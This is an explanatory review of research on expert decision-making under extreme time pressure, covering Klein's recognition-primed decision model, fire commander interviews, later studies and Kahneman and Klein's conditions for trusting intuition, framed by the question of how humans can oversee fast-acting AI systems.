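# Human decision-making under extreme time pressure and naturalistic decision research

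## What counts as extreme time pressure, and how it came to be studied

Naturalistic decision making (NDM) is the study of how experienced people decide in real settings with time pressure, uncertainty and high stakes. Its researchers interview and observe fire officers, airline pilots, naval commanders, intensive-care nurses and others, and try to work out what those people noticed and why they acted as they did. The field took shape in the United States in the 1980s, and the psychologist Gary Klein was among its founders. Until then, most research on decisions had taken place in laboratories, where volunteers chose among options that an experimenter had written out.

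The practical question behind this research is which judgments people can rely on when they have seconds or minutes, and which tend to go wrong without slower thought. Artificial intelligence makes the question more pressing. An AI system that acts on its own, by running programs or sending instructions to other computers, can take many steps while a person is still reading the first alarm. The person overseeing it may have a few minutes to judge whether the alarm is real and whether to shut the system off, probably in a situation they have never faced before. Firefighters, pilots and ships' crews have made hurried decisions for far longer, so the evidence about them is the natural place to start.

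The word "decision" has a broad sense in this field. Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, applies it whenever a person commits to one course of action while others were plausible, whether or not the person thought of the others. A decision point is a moment when more than one course was open, even if no one noticed it. A cue is a perceptible sign that carries information about a situation, such as smoke under the eaves or the reading on a dial. Situation awareness is a person's current understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. The term is easy to misuse. Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, an earlier report for design engineers, warned that the closely related phrase "situation assessment" can become an after-the-fact excuse for any mistake.

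Deliberation is the conscious comparison of options or explanations, alone or in a group. Psychologists often call fast, unconscious thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. In practice, people mix the two. In the 2008 article, Klein describes experts who recognize a familiar pattern (System 1) and then imagine the obvious action step by step to see whether it would succeed (System 2). Mental simulation, as this second step is called, examines a single option, so slow thinking doesn't always involve comparison.

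### The classical picture of choice

The older account of good decision-making comes from economics and game theory. In it, a person lists the options and the attributes that matter, weights each attribute, scores every option on every attribute, and picks the option with the highest weighted total. Researchers call this the weighted additive rule. For an option with scores x₁, x₂, x₃ and weights w₁, w₂, w₃, the total is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃.

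In *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988) trained volunteers to apply this rule and several simpler ones to problems such as choosing among four job candidates. In one example, leadership has a weight of 6, creativity 4 and experience 2. Candidate C, with ratings of 6, 6 and 3, scores 36 + 24 + 6 = 66. The other three score 60, 44 and 62, so C gets the job.

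Bettman and colleagues broke each rule into elementary operations, such as reading a number, multiplying, adding and comparing. A weighted count of these operations predicted well how long people took and how hard they found the task. Someone who looks up the weights again for each candidate needs 24 readings, 12 multiplications, 8 additions and 3 comparisons of totals. Thirty seconds would allow about 0.6 seconds for each of these 47 operations.

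Choosing a candidate is also an easy case, because the table of numbers already exists. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), the founding book of NDM, begins with a fire in a four-story apartment building. The commander sees no smoke at the front, finds a laundry chute burning at the side, and sends a crew inside to fight the fire from above. Soon smoke pours from the eaves. He calls for a second unit and switches the crew to a room-by-room search for residents. To follow the classical picture, he would have had to score at least five actions (attack the fire, evacuate, call for help, wet down the roof, protect the neighboring buildings) on lives, property, danger to the crew, use of resources and spread of the fire. Nobody had written down any of these scores, of which there would be at least 25, and several would have gone out of date when the smoke appeared.

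A defender of the classical picture can reply that it is a standard for judging choices, and that hurried people may approximate it with shortcuts. One shortcut is to find the most important attribute and take whichever option is best on it. For the job candidates, this takes 12 operations (reading three weights and four leadership ratings, and making five comparisons) and also picks C. But the shortcut can fail. In an example from the Psychonomic Society's *Weighting or besting?*, two hotels tie on price, the most important attribute. The next most important attribute favors hotel B, so a traveler who stopped there would book B, even though the full sum favors hotel A by 8 points.

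Still, the full calculation loses its advantage when there is no time to finish it. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) simulated ten ways of choosing on a computer and found that several shortcuts were more accurate than the weighted additive rule under a time limit. They suggest this is because a shortcut has fewer steps and so is further along when time runs out.

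### Fast decisions and forced decisions

People can decide quickly without being under time pressure. Klein and colleagues also describe a banker with agonizing facial pain. An emergency physician suspected stress, a dentist replaced two fillings, and another specialist did a root canal, but the attacks kept getting worse. Then a neurologist diagnosed trigeminal neuralgia, a nerve disorder, within five minutes. Nothing in the story suggests that the neurologist was in a hurry. The case was typical, and the neurologist knew the disorder. Klein's explanation, in his 1993 report, is that a skilled person's first idea is often workable, and the person can then stop searching.

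The reverse also happens. In another of the book's stories, a composite of several real ones, the managers of a computer-memory company argue all weekend about rushing a product to market ahead of a rival. Two days is a long time for a firefighter, but it is short for a decision that may determine the company's future.

Time pressure depends on how much time a person has to think and how much time deliberation would take. It becomes extreme when only seconds or minutes are available and proper deliberation would need more. Unlike a pilot who has only ten seconds, a specialist who answers in ten seconds but has an hour can look again if something seems off. A study of unhurried experts who answer quickly and well is therefore weak evidence about people who have to hurry.

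The first workable idea is not always good enough. Klein thought it probably a mistake to choose a nuclear waste site that way, and equally a mistake to compare options feature by feature when an engine fails as an aircraft accelerates for takeoff. Comparing options suits problems where people must justify the choice, settle a conflict or find the best answer, if the goals are clear and the data are good.

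### The decision window

The decision window is the time left for thinking before harm becomes irreversible, after subtracting the time to detect the problem, pass the news on and carry out the action:

decision window = time to irreversible harm − detection time − communication time − execution time

Suppose a faulty program in a hospital starts deleting patient records at noon and will overwrite the last backup at 12:12, after which nobody can recover them. The monitoring software takes 7 minutes to raise an alarm. The technician who sees it needs 1.5 minutes to reach the duty manager, the only person with the authority to stop the program, and stopping it takes 2.5 minutes. That leaves the manager 12 − 7 − 1.5 − 2.5 = 1 minute to judge whether the alarm is genuine and whether to take down a system that doctors are using.

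Learning to think twice as fast would save the manager 30 seconds. Halving the time the alarm takes to sound would save 3.5 minutes, widening the window from 1 minute to 4.5. Letting the technician cut off the program without asking would add another 1.5 minutes, but the decision would then fall to someone who may know less about how the shutdown would affect patients. If the alarm took 9 minutes, the window would be minus 1 minute, and even a talented, well-trained manager could not save the records.

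Nuclear engineers already do this kind of arithmetic. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, sets it out in guidance for estimating how reliably operators will act during a fire at a power plant. Analysts start with the period from the beginning of the event to irreversible damage and subtract the delay until the operators acknowledge a cue. What remains must exceed the time for thinking plus the time for acting, which includes walking to the equipment and putting on protective clothing. The guidance also defines a time margin:

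time margin = (time available − time required) ÷ time required

If the hospital manager uses the whole minute to think, 3.5 minutes remain when the news arrives. The manager needs all 3.5, so the margin is zero. With the faster alarm, 7 minutes remain and the margin is 100 percent.

These sums depend on accurate estimates, and the NRC is wary of optimistic ones. In one of its examples, the quickest operators can align a valve in 15 to 20 minutes, while 65 crews have all done it within 35, so the NRC tells analysts to use 35 minutes. A fire can also set off false alarms, which lengthen the delay, or disable the instruments completely. If operators get no cue, the NRC assumes they will not respond, and analysts set the probability of failure at 1.

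The time to irreversible harm is often the hardest number to get. For a reactor, engineers can calculate it from the physics of heat and water. A fire commander has to estimate, under pressure, how long a roof will hold, and one who guesses too low will rush unnecessarily.

### From chess to the Dayton workshop

Research on fast expert judgment began with chess. In work first published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked skilled players to think aloud while they looked for the best move. They took one move at a time, played it forward in their heads, and kept or dropped it, rarely comparing the strengths of different moves. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, recount that grandmasters usually found the most promising moves quickly, while mediocre players often did not consider them.

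William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed in 1973 that chess skill is a kind of perception. In their account, a master who recognizes a familiar arrangement of pieces can think of a good move without calculating every possibility. They estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns and that strong players need about a decade of serious play to learn them. Simon later defined intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory. If that is right, recognition explains good snap judgments, and a person who lacks the patterns has no reason to expect to make one.

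Chess has fixed rules and every piece is in plain view, so it was not obvious that the finding would apply to fires or battles. Meanwhile, engineers had built decision aids on classical models, but Klein reports that operators avoided them because they did not think in the way the aids required. In 1985 the US Army Research Institute started a program to make decision research more useful in practice, which funded Klein's first study of fire commanders, among other work. In an account of that study on a USDA Forest Service page, Klein recalls that researchers had for years been asking college sophomores to choose among given options with a clear goal. The Navy took an interest after the cruiser USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

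In September 1989 the Army institute sponsored a three-day workshop in Dayton, Ohio. Just over 30 people came from the military, NASA, private firms and universities, and their subjects ranged from weather forecasting to nuclear control rooms. They had circulated outlines of book chapters in advance and spent the meeting discussing them. The book came out in 1993. One chapter reviewed nine models of how people decide in the field. The researchers who developed the models had worked separately but, as Klein later wrote, had reached similar conclusions: people used experience to classify a situation quickly and did not generate sets of options to compare.

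Klein and colleagues list time stress as only one of eight features that make real settings hard. Others include poorly structured problems, shifting goals, high stakes and the involvement of several people. These features usually occur together, which is a reason to study them in the field, but a field study can seldom show how much of a result is due to time pressure. The psychologist Michael Doherty questioned whether a method that describes decisions without evaluating them could ever explain bad ones. As Kahneman and Klein acknowledge, NDM researchers also tend to rely on colleagues' judgments to identify experts, and those judgments can be wrong. Laboratory studies have limits too. One study in the 1993 book found that judges and parole officers recommended different sentences in a simulation than they did in court.

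A rival tradition, heuristics and biases, grew out of the failures of experts. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually works, and a bias is the systematic error it produces when it doesn't. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at forecasting outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas did better almost every time. Daniel Kahneman read Meehl's book a year later, while assessing officer candidates for the Israeli army. He had felt sure he could tell who would do well, but reports from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. He called this unearned confidence the illusion of validity. In 1969 Kahneman and Amos Tversky began studying how researchers choose sample sizes, and found that even expert statisticians, including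 two who had written textbooks, chose badly when they trusted their intuition. Researchers in this tradition expect a formula to beat an expert, while those in naturalistic decision making (NDM) expect the expert to have noticed something the formula leaves out. Kahneman and Klein, one from each camp, eventually worked together to determine when each side is right.

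## Recognizing a situation and acting on the first workable option

When Klein began interviewing fire officers in 1985, they told him that they never made decisions. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, recalls asking one of them to describe his last fire. The man had parked the truck, got out his hoses and gone into the house. When Klein asked why he hadn't worked from outside, he said he obviously had to go in, because spraying water from outside would have pushed the fire deeper into the building. He had taken account of the kind of fire, the structure of the house and the distance to its neighbors, but had never felt that he was choosing between two courses of action.

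Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, proposed the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model to explain rapid decisions. In this model, an expert recognizes a situation as typical, considers the first action that comes to mind and checks it by imagining how it would go. If the fit is obvious, the expert may skip the check.

### From cues to action

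The process starts with cues. A commander arriving at a fire looks at the color and amount of the smoke, the age and materials of the building, the wind, and any sign that people are still inside. Some cues are hard to put into words. At a fire in a plastics factory, firefighters on the roof reported that it felt spongy. Any roof can feel spongy to someone inexperienced, so the commander climbed up to check. He concluded that the fire was probably burning directly beneath them and ordered everyone off. He needed to have walked on both solid and weakened roofs to tell the difference, because a written description would not have taught him.

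The cues then match a familiar type of situation. Klein and colleagues call this type a prototype, a blend of many similar incidents in memory. They had expected commanders to reason from particular past fires but found only three such decisions. In one, a commander noticed a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had fallen during a fire, and ordered the crowd back.

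A decision maker who recognizes a situation as a familiar type also recognizes which goals make sense, which cues to watch, what to expect next, and what action is typical. For example, the commander at a chemical plant fire saw that nearby storage tanks could explode, so his first goal was to cool them. A novice might have started with foam, the usual choice for burning chemicals because it smothers the flames. But water cools better than foam, and using both at once would have diluted the foam. The commander therefore ordered water, watched the steam and heat waves coming off the tanks until an explosion seemed unlikely, then shut off the water and switched to foam.

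When a situation differs a little from the usual type, the commander may run a mental simulation before giving the order. At one car crash, the driver was unconscious inside a car whose doors would not open. Firefighters were yelling for the "jaws of life", a hydraulic tool for prying metal apart, which was the standard procedure. But the commander of the rescue squad noticed that the roof had come away from its supports, so the crew could push it off and lift the driver out. He spent a few seconds imagining the angle of the lift, how to support the driver's back, and when to turn the body. The lift worked in his head, and he ran through it at least once more before giving the order. The crew got the driver out.

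If the simulation turns up a flaw, the commander tries to repair the action, and if that fails, drops it and goes on to the next. This happened during a rescue on a highway overpass. A semi-conscious woman had jumped and was hanging face down over one of the metal supports of a road sign, while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander considered four ideas in turn:

1. A Kingsley harness, the standard equipment, fastens from the front. Moving her into position would have endangered both her and the crew, and he thought that attaching it from behind would strain her back.
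2. A Howd strap, the standard alternative, also fastens from the front.
3. He tried to think of another way to use the Howd strap, but came up with nothing simple enough to talk his crew through.
4. A ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder, fastens easily from behind and has only one buckle. He sent for one.

All this happened within a minute of his arrival. He considered only whether each device would work, without comparing it with the others.

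The ladder belt didn't work either. These belts fit sturdy firefighters in thick coats, and the woman, who was slender, slipped through hers. Luckily, another crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realized only afterward that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Firefighters no longer thought of rope as a main rescue tool. Mental simulation lets people check the actions they have already thought of, but it doesn't help them think of better ones. When hurried, they can also miss a flaw in the action they are checking.

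In an emergency, a commander who considers options one at a time has an action ready if time runs out, but one who is still comparing options may not. Imagining an action can also help the commander improve it, whereas scoring a fixed list of options only picks one of them. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. But as Klein and colleagues point out, he did not explain how people find such an option without first producing a long list. They argue that experience brings a workable one to mind early, often first.

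### Three variants of the model

Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, describes three variants. In a simple match, the person recognizes the situation and the typical action and goes ahead. Klein thinks this is probably the most common. In evaluating an action, the person understands the situation but isn't sure the obvious action will succeed, so they simulate it, as in the car crash and overpass cases.

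Diagnosing an unclear situation is harder. The cues may be ambiguous from the start, or something may happen that doesn't fit the person's initial understanding. The person then tries to build a story that explains the evidence. If two explanations seem possible, the person may build a story for each and judge which is more consistent and plausible.

The original RPD model had no separate place for diagnosis. Adding it was a significant change, because people who compare two explanations are deliberating, even if they never compare two actions. The revised model allows for experts in a hurry to stop and think, but predicts that they will think mostly about what is happening, because once they know that, the action tends to be obvious.

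### When an expectation fails

Expectations help a person notice that they have misread a situation. At the plastics factory, the commander first aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke. If the water was reaching the place where the fire was burning, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was farther inside. He had not known that a much larger wing lay behind the part of the factory he could see.

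A fire captain led his crew into a burning house, where they saw flames toward the back and sprayed them. The water didn't have the effect he expected, and the room was intensely hot and strangely quiet. The captain had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement, which explained why the water had done so little and why the room was so hot yet quiet.

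The captain attributed his order to a "sixth sense". In Klein and colleagues' explanation, the situation no longer matched the type he had recognized, because heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together in a fire and here they didn't. He didn't need to work out why, since leaving was a sensible response to almost any explanation and staying to investigate could have killed the crew. Three of the decisions that the researchers attributed to matching were mismatches of this sort.

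Unexpected cues don't help a decision maker who explains them away. Klein reviewed 25 poor decisions in a database and found that lack of experience was by far the main cause. A smaller number came from a lack of timely information. In the rest, the decision maker had all the information needed but explained away each cue and held on to a mistaken belief.

Responders sometimes mistake a situation for a familiar one and notice nothing odd until it is too late. *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations* (Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues, 2026) discusses the 2013 disaster at a fertilizer depot in West, Texas. The cues pointed to a building fire, and the crews attacked it as they would any other, unaware of how quickly it could set off the ammonium nitrate on the site. The explosion killed several firefighters.

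### The fireground study

The model grew out of interviews with 26 officers in 1985. Klein and colleagues approached ten fire departments, and seven took part. The officers had an average of 23 years' experience, and all had at least 12. They described 32 challenging or unusual incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak.

An interview usually lasted about two hours. The officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then went back over it to reconstruct the timeline. For each decision point, they asked what the officer had seen and wanted to achieve, what other options there had been, and how someone less experienced might have gone wrong. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes this technique, called the critical decision method. Researchers have since used it in dozens of projects.

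Klein and colleagues found that commanders handled 127 of 156 decision points (81 percent) by matching the situation to a type and only 18 (12 percent) by comparing options. In the other 11, the situation was unfamiliar and they had to construct an action. Commanders made 122 of the 156 decisions in less than a minute. The researchers had expected them to compare only two options, a hypothesis they thought was radical but that turned out to be too conservative.

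| | Oil pumping station fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How the commander decided** | | | |
| Matched the situation to a type | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Constructed a new action | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| **Time taken** | | | |
| Under 1 minute | 6 | 116 | 122 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Over 5 minutes | 9 | 0 | 9 |
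| **Decision points** | 22 | 134 | 156 |

The researchers also rated the urgency of each decision. Someone's life was under threat at 39 decision points. Commanders relied on matching at 37 of these, constructed an action at two and compared options at none.

Even the comparisons were often quick, and five of the ten, leaving out the pumping station, took less than a minute. In one case a commander had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away. The firefighter could climb the remaining side rails or use a hand ladder, and the commander chose the ladder because it was safer. Another commander feared that leaking gas would start a fire in an empty house, and considered whether to break in or look for the owners or a key. He left the door alone because he worried that people already thought of firefighters as "ax-wielding morons". In choices like these, one consideration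 such as safety or speed decided the choice, and nobody scored each option on a list of attributes as the classical picture of choice requires.

### The oil pumping station

One fire went very differently. In midwinter, with a wind chill of −40 °F, a tank ruptured at a rural station that pumped oil and gas to the Midwest. The oil caught fire and sent up flames more than 50 feet high. Other tanks seemed about to explode, and pipes from the station ran under the nearby town. The site had no water, very little foam, and few roads for bringing in engines.

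Fire companies came from six small towns, and at first no one was clearly in charge. Many firefighters wore masks against the cold, which made it hard to tell who the commander was. They tried to spray foam on a tank, but the trucks had to stay too far back and the wind was too strong. After two days of trying to figure out what to do, they spent the third day just planning. The commander later said "our heads were like stone". It took seven days to contain the fire. Klein and colleagues credit much of the success to outside consultants who had fought fires of this size and saw at once what was needed.

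The fire was so large that the researchers counted it as three incidents, with a total of 22 decision points. Fifteen of these decisions took more than two minutes, compared with 4 of the 134 in all the other incidents. Commanders compared options in 8 of the 22 decisions (36 percent), against 7 percent in the other incidents.

Of the fires in the study, this one is the most relevant to how people would cope with an AI incident unlike any they had seen, but it is also the hardest to interpret. The crews lacked experience of such fires, but they also had more time. The researchers gave 19 of the 22 decisions one of the two lowest ratings for urgency, compared with 42 of the 134 decisions elsewhere in the study. The crews also made many of their decisions in groups, which Klein and colleagues suspected might account for much of the deliberation. We can't tell from one fire how much each of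 these factors mattered.

It does show that experienced people can lose their speed when they have no pattern to match. They still handled 10 of the 22 decisions by recognition, presumably because parts of the job were familiar. Long discussion did not make up for the missing experience, but finding people who already had it helped.

### What the interviews leave open

The most obvious objection is that the officers were describing their thoughts from memory. Eleven of the 32 incidents were more than three years old. The floor collapse had happened ten years earlier, and Klein and colleagues give two versions of it. In one, everyone gets out and the floor falls within a minute. In the other, the crew notice on the way out that a man is missing. The captain stays to find him, although he had sent the man outside for a break, and jumps from a window as the floor of the next room gives way.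 The heat, the quiet and the order to leave appear in both versions. But if the story could change this much, an option the captain considered for two seconds and rejected could easily be missing from it.

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often give inaccurate accounts of their own mental processes. Klein and colleagues tried to guard against this by asking officers what they had seen, heard and thought at a particular moment, and never simply why they had acted. They also looked first for signs of rules and comparison, and considered other explanations only when they found none. This makes it less likely that the officers were telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear, especially as the answers contradicted the researchers' hypothesis. Even so, the researchers presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for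 the model.

A second problem is that the researchers had to infer many of the decision points. Officers usually couldn't think of an alternative, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, or suggested something themselves. They counted a decision point whenever they could find two options, which lowers the share of comparisons because nobody compares an obvious action with a foolish one. If 50 of the 127 matches weren't real choices, removing them would leave 106 decision points, and the 18 comparisons would make up 17 percent. The 12 percent figure is therefore uncertain, but comparison would still be uncommon.

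The coding is a more serious weakness. The researchers read and criticized one another's analyses, but never formally measured whether two people would put the same decision in the same category. Their discussion mentions 16 comparisons, but their tables contain 18. They also found it hard to tell matching apart from following a procedure, and put no decisions in the category for procedural rules. An officer who acted at once and reported no alternative could have been recognizing a pattern or doing what the manual required. The interviews are therefore better evidence that commanders rarely compared options than of what they did instead.

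The decision times are also rough. When an officer said "immediately", the researchers recorded less than a minute. More importantly, they acknowledge that the estimates cover only the time spent choosing an action, not the time spent understanding the situation. A commander who needs 20 seconds to choose may already have spent several minutes walking around the building. "Under a minute" therefore understates the time an expert needs to reach a decision.

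The researchers were studying how commanders decide, so they did not score whether the decisions were right, though they noticed some errors of judgment. Officers had picked only five of the incidents partly because the outcome disappointed them. Klein and MacGregor also warn that rank and long service don't guarantee skill. We can't tell from these interviews alone how often the first action that looked workable was a good one.

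### Later tests

Other interviews produced similar results. Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, questioned 31 experienced crew members of US Navy cruisers about 14 real incidents and identified 183 decisions. Of these, 103 were about what was happening, which fits the later emphasis on diagnosis. When the crews decided what to do, they compared several options only 5 percent of the time. This was not a fully independent check, because it used the same method and Klein co-wrote the journal article that followed, Kaempf, Klein and colleagues (1996), *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments*.

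According to Klein, the RPD model accounted for between 50 and 95 percent of decisions in studies of tank platoon leaders, firefighters, military planners and design engineers. At the low end, half the decisions did not fit the model. The engineers seldom compared options even though they were under little time pressure, so recognition can't be only a response to hurry. Klein also cites studies that did not depend on memories of past incidents. For example, researchers watched videos of flight crews handling emergencies in a simulator and ran exercises with British Army officers. The crews and officers rarely compared options either.

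Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) returned the research to real fires by using helmet cameras to record UK fire commanders at incidents. They coded the footage independently and used it to prompt the commanders' memories. They found that the commanders' decisions departed markedly from the step-by-step models behind the official guidance. Cardiff University's *Improving decision-making in the emergency services*, an account of this research, adds that commanders relied on instinct and their experience of similar situations. The footage shows the order of events and what the commander could see, which partly answers the objection about memory, but it cannot show an option that someone silently considered and dropped.

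The same researchers then tried to change how commanders decide by teaching them "decision controls", a rapid mental checklist of goals, likely consequences, and risks against benefits. In virtual reality and at staged fires, commanders with this training planned more explicitly, relied less on instinct and had better situation awareness than those with traditional training. So the habits Klein described come partly from how fire services train people, and commanders have time for a short deliberate check in at least some emergencies. These findings don't show whether the check leads to better results at real fires.

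Reale, Salwei and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Making During High-Risk Events*, reviewed 32 studies of trained professionals, 19 of them in healthcare. Every study that analyzed decision strategies reported recognition-primed ones. But analytical strategies were also prominent, especially where people had more time or were trained to come up with several explanations. The review is good evidence that recognition is widespread, but weaker evidence of how much people rely on it, because a study can report a strategy that people used only some of the time.

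Kern and colleagues are studying the first minutes of emergencies through workshops, observation and virtual-reality exercises in which participants wear eye trackers and other sensors. Eye tracking could show which cues commanders looked at before giving an order, which they may not remember or even know. Their 2026 paper describes the approach but reports no results.

Laboratory experiments are better suited to testing whether the first option is any good. In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (Klein, Wolf and colleagues, 1995), 16 skilled players thought aloud while looking for a good move in each of four difficult positions. The positions came from games that grandmasters had already analyzed, awarding points to the moves they considered playable. Only 20 of the 124 legal moves had earned points, so players choosing at random would have found a playable move in about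 10 of the 64 trials (16 players with four positions each). The first move the players thought of was playable in 41 of them.

The players' first ideas were playable far more often than expected by chance, but 23 of the 64, more than a third, were not. The players could go on to consider other moves, while a fire commander who acts on the first idea may not be able to try another.

In *Take the First*, Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab (2003) ran a similar test with handball players, who watched video of a game until the picture froze. The players named the first action that came to mind, then any others they could think of, and finally chose the best. Their earlier ideas tended to be better than their later ones, and generating more options did not generally improve the final choice. Skill seems to matter, however. In later chess experiments, the first moves that lower-rated players thought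 of were not clearly better than the next ones.

In *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021) judged fire commanders' decisions against a standard and checked the coding, neither of which the 1985 study did. They put 43 UK commanders through two simulated emergencies. In one, children had fallen into a remote sinkhole, and official guidance permitted commanders to depart from standard procedure to save them, for instance by lowering a firefighter before the specialist team arrived. The other was a contained fire in a high-rise apartment that put no one in immediate danger and gave no reason to depart from procedure. Two researchers scored a subset of the videos separately and agreed on every one.

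Ten of the 43 commanders departed from procedure at the sinkhole, and 23 did so at the apartment fire, where a departure could mean sending in one crew without the second crew that should have protected its escape route. Five did what the guidance intended in both emergencies. Guidance can be wrong, and a simulation can't show whether the children would have lived. But these commanders had served for almost 23 years on average, about as long as the officers Klein interviewed, and even with that experience they did not reliably recognize when to follow the standard procedure and when to abandon it.

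## When a fast judgment deserves trust

Long service did not make the commanders' judgment reliable in those simulated emergencies, so something else must separate good snap judgments from bad ones. Kahneman and Klein spent several years working out what it is. They expected to disagree and mostly didn't. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Skilled intuition is recognition. A cue calls up something the expert has stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer.
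2. Recognition works only where there are valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relation to what happens next or to how an action turns out.
3. The person must have learned those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.
4. People can feel just as sure of an intuition when these conditions are missing.
5. Whether to trust an intuition therefore depends on the environment and on the person's history in it. How confident the person feels is a poor guide.

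Kahneman and Klein build their argument on Simon's definition of intuition as recognition. A nurse who senses that an infant is ill is recognizing cues, as anyone does who notices that a friend looks tired. She may be unable to name the cues, but they have to exist, and she has to have learned them. Otherwise her intuition could be correct only by luck or magic, and Kahneman and Klein "do not believe in magic".

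### Valid cues and useful feedback

Kahneman and Klein call a setting with such cues a high-validity environment. They put firefighting and medicine in this category, since a building about to collapse or an infant about to fall ill probably shows early signs. Outcomes in these environments can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses plenty of hands, but the game is regular enough for the player to learn which bets pay off over time.

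In a zero-validity environment, nobody can predict the outcome from the information available. The future price of a single stock is nearly this unpredictable, because if public information reliably pointed to a rise, buyers would already have pushed the price up. Long-range political forecasting is another case. In a study the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 2005, highly educated, experienced political experts made long-term forecasts that were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task rather than the experts. In their example, if the three fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would surely have gone very differently, but no one can say how.

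Bad feedback can produce wrong intuitions even where good cues exist. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments with such feedback "wicked". His best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient on the ward was about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling the patient's tongue, then went on to the next patient without washing his hands. He was spreading the disease himself, so his hunches kept coming true, and more practice would only have made him more confident in them.

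*Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) uses "wicked" more broadly, for feedback that is distorted, ambiguous or delayed. An emergency-room physician sees what happens to a patient in the next few hours but often not in the next few months. A manager finds out how the people they hired perform but never learns how the ones they turned away would have performed. Emergencies often provide similarly poor feedback. An operator who shuts down a pump on a hunch may never find out whether it would have failed.

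The amount of practice people need varies widely. One estimate for chess masters is 10,000 hours, though Larrick and Feiler note that some players have become grandmasters in about 3,000. A child learns to tell dogs from cats after seeing fairly few of either. People eventually stop learning from easy cases. They can also learn from cases they never faced, by reading textbooks, studying rare cases and using simulators. Pilots, for example, use simulators to practice failures that would be too dangerous to rehearse in the air, but people can learn from a simulator only the cues its designers knew about.

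### Skilled at one task and not at another

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had disagreed about experts because they had studied different ones. Decision researchers had mostly looked at people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive psychologists had looked at fields such as physics, where the subject matter holds still. Shanteau reviewed the evidence on each profession and sorted them:

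| Performance | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

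Shanteau thought experts judged better in professions with predictable outcomes, plenty of experience and good feedback, among other features. He also thought it helped if what they judged didn't change. Test pilots don't fit that last idea well, and neither do fire commanders if Kahneman and Klein are right that they can develop reliable intuitions. A commander can learn how fires tend to change, even when they change by the minute.

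Kahneman and Klein call the mixed pattern in the last row fractionated expertise, and they think it is the rule in most professions. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Skill can differ even between two questions that sound almost alike. Larrick and Feiler point out that a financial analyst can estimate what a company's stock is worth from its earnings and the market's usual price-to-earnings ratio, but can't reliably predict whether the price will go up.

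So whether to trust a fire commander or physician depends on the particular judgment. A commander who has seen hundreds of house fires has good grounds for a hunch about a staircase, but has had no chance to learn how a skyscraper behaves when the heat shielding on its steel supports is damaged. In a crisis, people tend to turn to whoever has the title, and neither they nor the expert can easily tell which judgments fall outside the expert's skill.

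### How well nurses detect infection

Neonatal nurses are a favorite example of skilled intuition. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter reported in 1993 that experienced nurses could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Interviews about particular cases revealed a range of cues, including some that were missing from the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training program.

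*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) gives an example of such knowledge. Militello interviewed 19 nurses about necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease of low-birth-weight infants that kills 20 to 40 percent of those affected. Textbooks listed the signs without separating early ones from late ones. Almost any early sign, such as a slightly larger belly or traces of blood in the stool, is likely to appear during a healthy infant's stay and means little alone, so the nurses looked for combinations. They watched an infant more closely after one or two early bowel signs. If signs of infection appeared too, such as a change of color or more pauses in breathing, they usually told a doctor or the nurse in charge. If the abdomen was hard or discolored, they called the doctor immediately.

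We can't tell from these interviews how often the nurses were right. Militello began by asking each nurse for a case in which her suspicion had proved correct, and asked about false alarms and missed cases only afterward. She also found few differences between nurses with about ten years in intensive care and those with about two. Perhaps two years is enough to learn the pattern, or perhaps the interviews couldn't detect the difference.

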